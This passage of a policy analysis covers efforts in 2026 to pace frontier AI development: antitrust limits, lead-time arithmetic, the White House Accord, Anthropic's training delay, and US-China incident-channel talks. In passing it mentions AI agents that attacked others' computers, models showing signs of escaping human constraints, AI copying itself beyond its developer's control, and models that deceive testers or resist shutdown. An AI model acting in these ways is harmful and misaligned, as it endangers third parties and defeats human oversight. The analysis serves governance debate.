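The companies can argue that agreeing with an essay is not the same as making a deal. Courts also let rivals lobby the government together, so the companies can jointly ask for a law that slows them all down, even if they are not allowed to arrange the slowdown themselves. President Trump later signed a document in which the companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards, so a federal prosecution looks unlikely. But a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act, and customers can sue whatever the Justice Department does.

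A body with government supervision would be safer. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body for testing advanced models. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared.

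*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and argues that safety talks can be organised without one. This is plausible for sharing test results or reporting incidents. It is harder to see how companies could set a joint speed limit without an exemption, because such a limit would be an agreement to compete less.

### How far a leader can slow down

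Even a lawful agreement among American companies would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei says coordinated pacing could avoid sacrificing the American lead. Taken strictly, his claim means the democracies can delay their progress by at most the length of their lead.

Suppose the lead is eight months and both sides have been moving at the same speed. The leader now slows to a fraction *f* of that speed, while the follower carries on. Each month the leader gives up 1 − *f* months of progress, so the lead disappears after

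8/(1 − *f*)

months. A leader that stops completely can wait for 8 months. At half speed it can continue for 16 months, and at three-quarters speed for 32. In every case the delay adds up to eight months. If the leader wants to keep three months in reserve, it can spend only five, which pays for ten months at half speed.

Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. An eight-month lead would be too short for that, so the democracies would have to either lengthen their lead through export controls or take the third step and persuade China to slow down as well.

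Anthropic emphasises export controls. After the essay, Sarah Heck, who runs its public policy, called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. In two published scenarios for 2028, Anthropic also argues that the democracies lead mainly because they have more compute. According to Tokenfeed, in the favourable scenario the United States closes loopholes in its export controls, passes laws against distillation, and ends up with a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that happened, the lead would be just enough for an extra year or two. But the controls might also make China more determined to race.

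**An uncertain lead.** Nobody knows the true lead. Epoch AI's estimates compare released models, and either side could have a better one in private. Suppose a government thinks leads of 4, 8 and 12 months are equally likely. If it delayed by the average, eight months, it would have a one-in-three chance of falling four months behind and the same chance of ending up level. To be sure of not falling behind, it could delay by at most four months.

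**A follower that learns.** The simple formula also assumes that the follower's speed does not depend on the leader's. Chinese developers learn from American research and from the answers of American models, so they might slow down when the Americans do. Let *s* be the share of the follower's progress that depends on new work by the leader. The lead then lasts for

8/((1 − *f*)(1 − *s*))

months. The table compares the three cases.

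| Leader's speed | Eight-month lead | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead, half of the follower's progress depends on the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| Half | 16 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| Three-quarters | 32 months | 16 months | 64 months |

The last column is probably too generous. A follower can keep copying what the leader has already released, so it may not slow down until it has nearly caught up. A follower's reliance on learning from the leader therefore does more to prevent it from overtaking the leader than to stop it from narrowing the gap.

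A slowdown may put less of the American lead at risk if METR's estimate is right. If American developers now move twice as fast as before and Chinese developers do not, the Americans could halve their speed and keep their whole lead. But Chinese companies can also use AI in their research, and METR measured only Anthropic.

A country can also use up its lead too early. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. If the United States used up its eight months while AI models were still fairly safe, it would be level with its rival at the most dangerous stage, and the model predicts the least care when rivals are level. This is a reason to save most of the delay until it can do the most good, which requires someone to recognise that moment.

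### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Trump invited the companies to Washington. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, uses Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories besides Trump as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

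The text fills a single page, plus one for signatures, and carries the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
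2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording matters most in the second and third layers. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, in which the test is whether the controls "are operating as intended". Because each company decides what its controls are intended to do, a company with weak controls could pass its audit as long as they worked as designed. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, makes the broader complaint that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own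 oversight.

The Accord also has no deadlines and creates no new legal requirements. It says only that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A regulator could perhaps accuse a company of deceiving its customers if it broke a public promise, but it is hard to prove that a company has broken promises this general.

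None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The Accord is closer to Amodei's first step than to the pacing he had asked for, and it doesn't give evaluators lasting access to a company's daily work. He signed it and called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left questions about frontier AI unanswered.

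Self-regulation looked less convincing by the end of the same day. Basu writes that while Altman was on stage presenting OpenAI's new products, the *New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier. The second layer of the Accord relies on an internal team, which can do little if executives ignore it. The board committee in the fourth layer is meant to prevent that, but it can only do so if the warnings reach it.

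### What had changed by December

By early December the companies had let outsiders see more of their work, but had done little to slow it down. Amodei wrote in his second essay, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. On 4 December LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten more principles for responsible AI. The principles came out of a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

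A dispute at OpenAI showed how work with outside evaluators can lead to conflict. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers denied this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and that he considered this communication part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

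Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, evaluators learn much from the staff around them, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less. A company that lets evaluators in therefore needs written rules about what its employees may tell them.

In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for an American law. The first three would require companies to assess the risks of their models, have the models tested and audited, and let evaluators work inside the company. The other two would limit the speed of AI development. One would prevent full recursive self-improvement by making companies wait before using a new model to help build the next, and the other would pace frontier development more generally.

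Anthropic also took two steps of its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. According to Parekh, it delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) put the delay in the headline, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, because it was the clearest example so far of a leading company slowing itself down.

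Capability growth had not visibly slowed by then. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis titled its report on that model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but by November customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra.

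These releases are weak evidence about what companies did after September, because developers begin work on a model months before they sell it. Anthropic's delay could affect releases in 2027 at the earliest, and only if its researchers do not make up the time elsewhere. Neither Google nor OpenAI has yet shown any sign of delaying training in response. This may help the companies in court, because the consumers will struggle to show that they lost anything if no slowdown had happened.

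### Rules that suit the leaders

Many critics think Anthropic wants to slow down its competitors more than itself. Sacks suspected the same when he dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) argues that the word "frontier" works as a moat against competitors.

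The objection has some force whatever Amodei's motives are. Evaluators, audits and risk reports would cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Anthropic. A limit on the speed of development would also tend to keep the leaders ahead, because their rivals would find it harder to overtake them if every company had to move slowly.

The second essay answers part of it. Anthropic has now accepted a delay that its rivals have not, which is roughly what Sacks asked for. Amodei also opposes two provisions that a company seeking protection would normally want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. His position on state laws is firmer than the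 one in Anthropic's earlier draft bill.

The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much. Parekh notes, citing Reuters, that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay hardly mattered, or that the proposed law would favour the company. One morning's trading in a new and volatile share is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports rules that bind the largest developers and exempt small ones, and whether it keeps to its delay if OpenAI or Google pulls ahead.

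### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Even a sincere company has an incentive to judge its own model safe enough when a delay would be expensive.

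Amodei can reply that he has asked governments to require evaluators and write the limits into law. He does not propose that Anthropic supervise OpenAI. But the government declined, which weakens his reply, and the Accord returned the work to the companies. Huamani and Chan name Trump's resistance, competition and profit among the main obstacles.

Until that changes, someone has to take voluntary measures, and a company that slows itself down imposes nothing on the public. It becomes a regulator only when it helps decide what its competitors may do. Karpf's objection therefore applies much more to a standards body run by the three largest developers than to Anthropic's own delay. Such a body would be easier to trust if the companies did not choose its members, pay its evaluators directly or approve what it published.

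### Fourteen days

Supporters of a ban think the plan is far too small. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing down to 50, and advised stopping the car instead. After reading about the 14-day wait, he repeated that advice and wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85.

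Rough arithmetic supports him about the voluntary wait. Suppose each generation takes 12 weeks to develop with the newest model, which doubles the speed of research compared with the previous model. If researchers must use the older model for the first two weeks, they lose one week of work, and the next generation takes 13 weeks. Häggström supposes that six more generations might remain once self-improvement takes off, so the wait would add six weeks in all.

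Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumptions, this would add four to six weeks to each generation. Over six generations, the delay would total six to nine months, which is most or all of an eight-month lead. The legal proposal is therefore about as large as the lead argument allows, and much larger than Anthropic's own experiment.

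Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are too great to give up, and careful developers can make AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy depends on this last belief, since the company could not otherwise justify being in the race, and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it.

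In Häggström's comparison, driving more slowly helps only if the fog is thin enough for the driver to see the edge in time to brake. The two sides disagree about whether slowing AI development would help, which depends on whether tests can recognise a dangerous model before it does serious harm. Anthropic admitted in February that its own tests were often inconclusive, which is a reason to doubt that a modest slowdown is enough. Embedded evaluators and better research might improve the tests, and that would be a good use of the time gained by pacing.

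If one company stopped alone, its competitors would keep going. Many supporters of a ban accept this and direct their demands at governments. Team Human, a campaign described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), calls for an international agreement to slow AI down, which would have to include China.

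## The American and Chinese talks on AI risk

The last of Amodei's three steps, an understanding with authoritarian governments, depends mainly on China. Xi Jinping met Donald Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026, twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared. They agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to slow AI development.

### Earlier contacts

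In November 2023, Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, and a department of the foreign ministry led for China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing the risks of AI, while China seemed to treat the talks as one part of a wider effort to steady the relationship, much as it had treated talks on climate change.

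That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September summit, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give a machine that decision. The Geneva channel lapsed after the administration changed in Washington, and the Asia Society blames the lapse mainly on how the channel was staffed.

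### What the September summit agreed

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng then discussed AI during trade talks in New York, shortly before the September summit. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry counts that conversation as the first session.

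Economic officials have taken over a subject that diplomats and security officials handled in 2024. Bessent and He meet often and report to their leaders, so their talks may last longer than the Geneva channel did. But neither is an AI specialist, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt the safety talks.

Each government published its own account of the summit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

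The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text still uses "AI". The name could matter if the governments argue over what the channel covers, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers use it in a narrower sense that could exclude every model now in use.

Neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Even under that proposal, if the OpenAI agents that attacked other people's computers in July had got into a Chinese hospital, it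 is unclear whether the US government would have had to report it, how soon, or whether it would have had to name the company. The company would probably know first, but neither text requires companies to inform their governments.

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

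### Shenzhen in November

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he wanted the two sides to use the dialogue to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. This would go further than an incident channel, because a test can reveal a danger before it harms anyone.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also reached an agreement on military AI, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

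AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in two ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose its own target if an officer had ordered the attack, while the first would not. According to a headline on Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Until China confirms the agreement and the two governments publish its wording, it is weaker evidence of cooperation than the Lima understanding.

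It is unclear whether a session of the dialogue itself took place in November. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote on 24 November, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), that the next session was still due that month. The leaders' meeting may have taken its place.

The two countries kept competing during the talks. The American rule against renting restricted chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said in the CNBC interview that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the military agreement, and he was probably right, since keeping officers in charge of attacks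 does not require a country to train its next model more slowly.

### What a hotline can do

The incident channel reminds many people of the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because leaders are less likely to misunderstand a written message and have more time to think about their answer.

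The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft to help it. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for an American attack on Egypt, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why.

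Researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy worry about a similar mistake with AI, in which one country misreads a cyber incident as deliberate escalation. Suppose American AI agents get out of control and shut down part of China's power grid, and Chinese officials think there is a 40% chance that the US government ordered it. They expect an innocent government to explain itself quickly 90% of the time, and a guilty one to send a false explanation 50% of the time. If *g* is the chance of guilt before the message arrives, the chance afterwards is

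0.5*g*/(0.5*g* + 0.9(1 − *g*)),

which is 27% when *g* is 40%. Talk alone therefore helps only moderately. A message with details that the Chinese can check, such as which servers the agents are using and how to block them, would help much more. If a guilty government would send such details only 5% of the time, the chance of guilt falls to about 4%.

By the same calculation, if the Chinese expect a message and none comes, the chance of guilt rises from 40% to 77%. Before the channel existed, they would have learned little from silence. A government could therefore make a crisis worse by setting up a channel and then failing to use it, perhaps because a company was slow to admit what had happened.

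After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. The Chinese defence ministry blamed the Americans for creating the wrong atmosphere. An AI channel would therefore need officials with standing orders to answer it, however bad relations were.

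The hotline let leaders reassure each other in a crisis, but it did not limit weapons or remove the reasons to build more. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads when the hotline opened and about 40,000 in 1986.

### From warnings to limits

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could start a war. They also promised to give warning of some missile tests. In 1972 they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, which each side could count by satellite, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But they got around the limit by putting several warheads on each missile.

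The 1971 agreement would be the easiest to copy. Governments could list the AI incidents they must report, such as an AI that copies itself to computers its developer does not control, and set a deadline in hours for each. They would then have to pass laws requiring companies to report the same incidents to them.

To slow the race, the United States and China would also have to agree on a cap on compute, a way to verify the cap through the chips, rules that bind every developer in both countries, and a notice period for leaving the agreement. Neither government has mentioned any of these in what it has published about the dialogue.

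Talks could still make such a limit more likely by changing what the governments believe about the danger. Suppose, as in the model of a complete halt, that a government prefers a joint halt only if it puts the risk of losing control above 10%. If one side thinks the risk is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%, the second will build regardless of what the first does, and inspections can't change that. If shared test results persuade the second side that the risk is 15%, both would prefer a joint halt, and verification becomes useful. But the results could instead lower the first side's estimate below 10%, and then neither would want to halt.

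### How the race looks from Beijing

Some Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as a way to contain China. Amodei gives them reason to, because he wants to keep both the American lead and the limits on chip sales. By accepting those terms, China would be agreeing to stay behind, much as Germany would have by accepting Churchill's naval holiday.

Other Chinese writers take the danger seriously for its own sake. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Because the journal is written for party officials, the essay is better evidence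 of real concern than a speech to foreigners, but it does not show that the leadership would accept limits on Chinese companies.

In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, Xiao Junyong (2026) is more concerned about military uses. He warns that AI is moving into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making, and that time for cooperation is running short.

In June 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*. On 25 June, an article on the newspaper's website accused American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. The two articles are compatible if China wants cooperation that includes access to American technology.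 Many American officials want to cooperate on safety but keep the restrictions on that technology.

China also has plans for wider institutions. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li presented the organization partly as a way to share AI with poorer countries and keep the technology from being reserved for a few. It would give China influence as well as serve safety, and the Trump administration would see it as much like the global governance that Kratsios rejects.

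A country that is behind also has a selfish reason to ask for restraint, because it gains if only the leader slows down. Chinese appeals for safety, like those of American companies, may therefore be sincere or self-interested. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much more convincing than further appeals.

### What the talks might achieve next

Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), though it did not write the two leaders off. Most of the specialists also expect a modest outcome. Xiao Qian (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. She is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that warned about misread cyber incidents, and she finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years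 without official talks. At least one Chinese scholar thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and would start with narrow work on shared risks, such as exchanges about safety tests, exercises simulating an AI emergency, and agreed definitions of terms.

Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before releasing a powerful system.

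His proposal is closer to the others than it sounds, because the two countries could adopt such rules without a treaty. Each would require tests from its own companies and show the other country what the tests were. At first, neither would need to inspect the other's data centres, but they couldn't be sure that the rules were being enforced on both sides. The main obstacle is in Washington, where Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

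Sharing tests has risks too. A test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain information that helps someone make one, and detailed results would show how far ahead a company is. The governments could begin by sharing methods for detecting whether a model deceives its testers or resists being shut down, since both would want their own developers to use them.

Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, their fourth meeting that year. They still have tariff cuts and a trade truce to settle, so they may have little time for AI. They could still agree on a written definition of an incident or publish the military agreement in both languages. Both leaders are trying to avoid slowing AI development, and neither step would do so.
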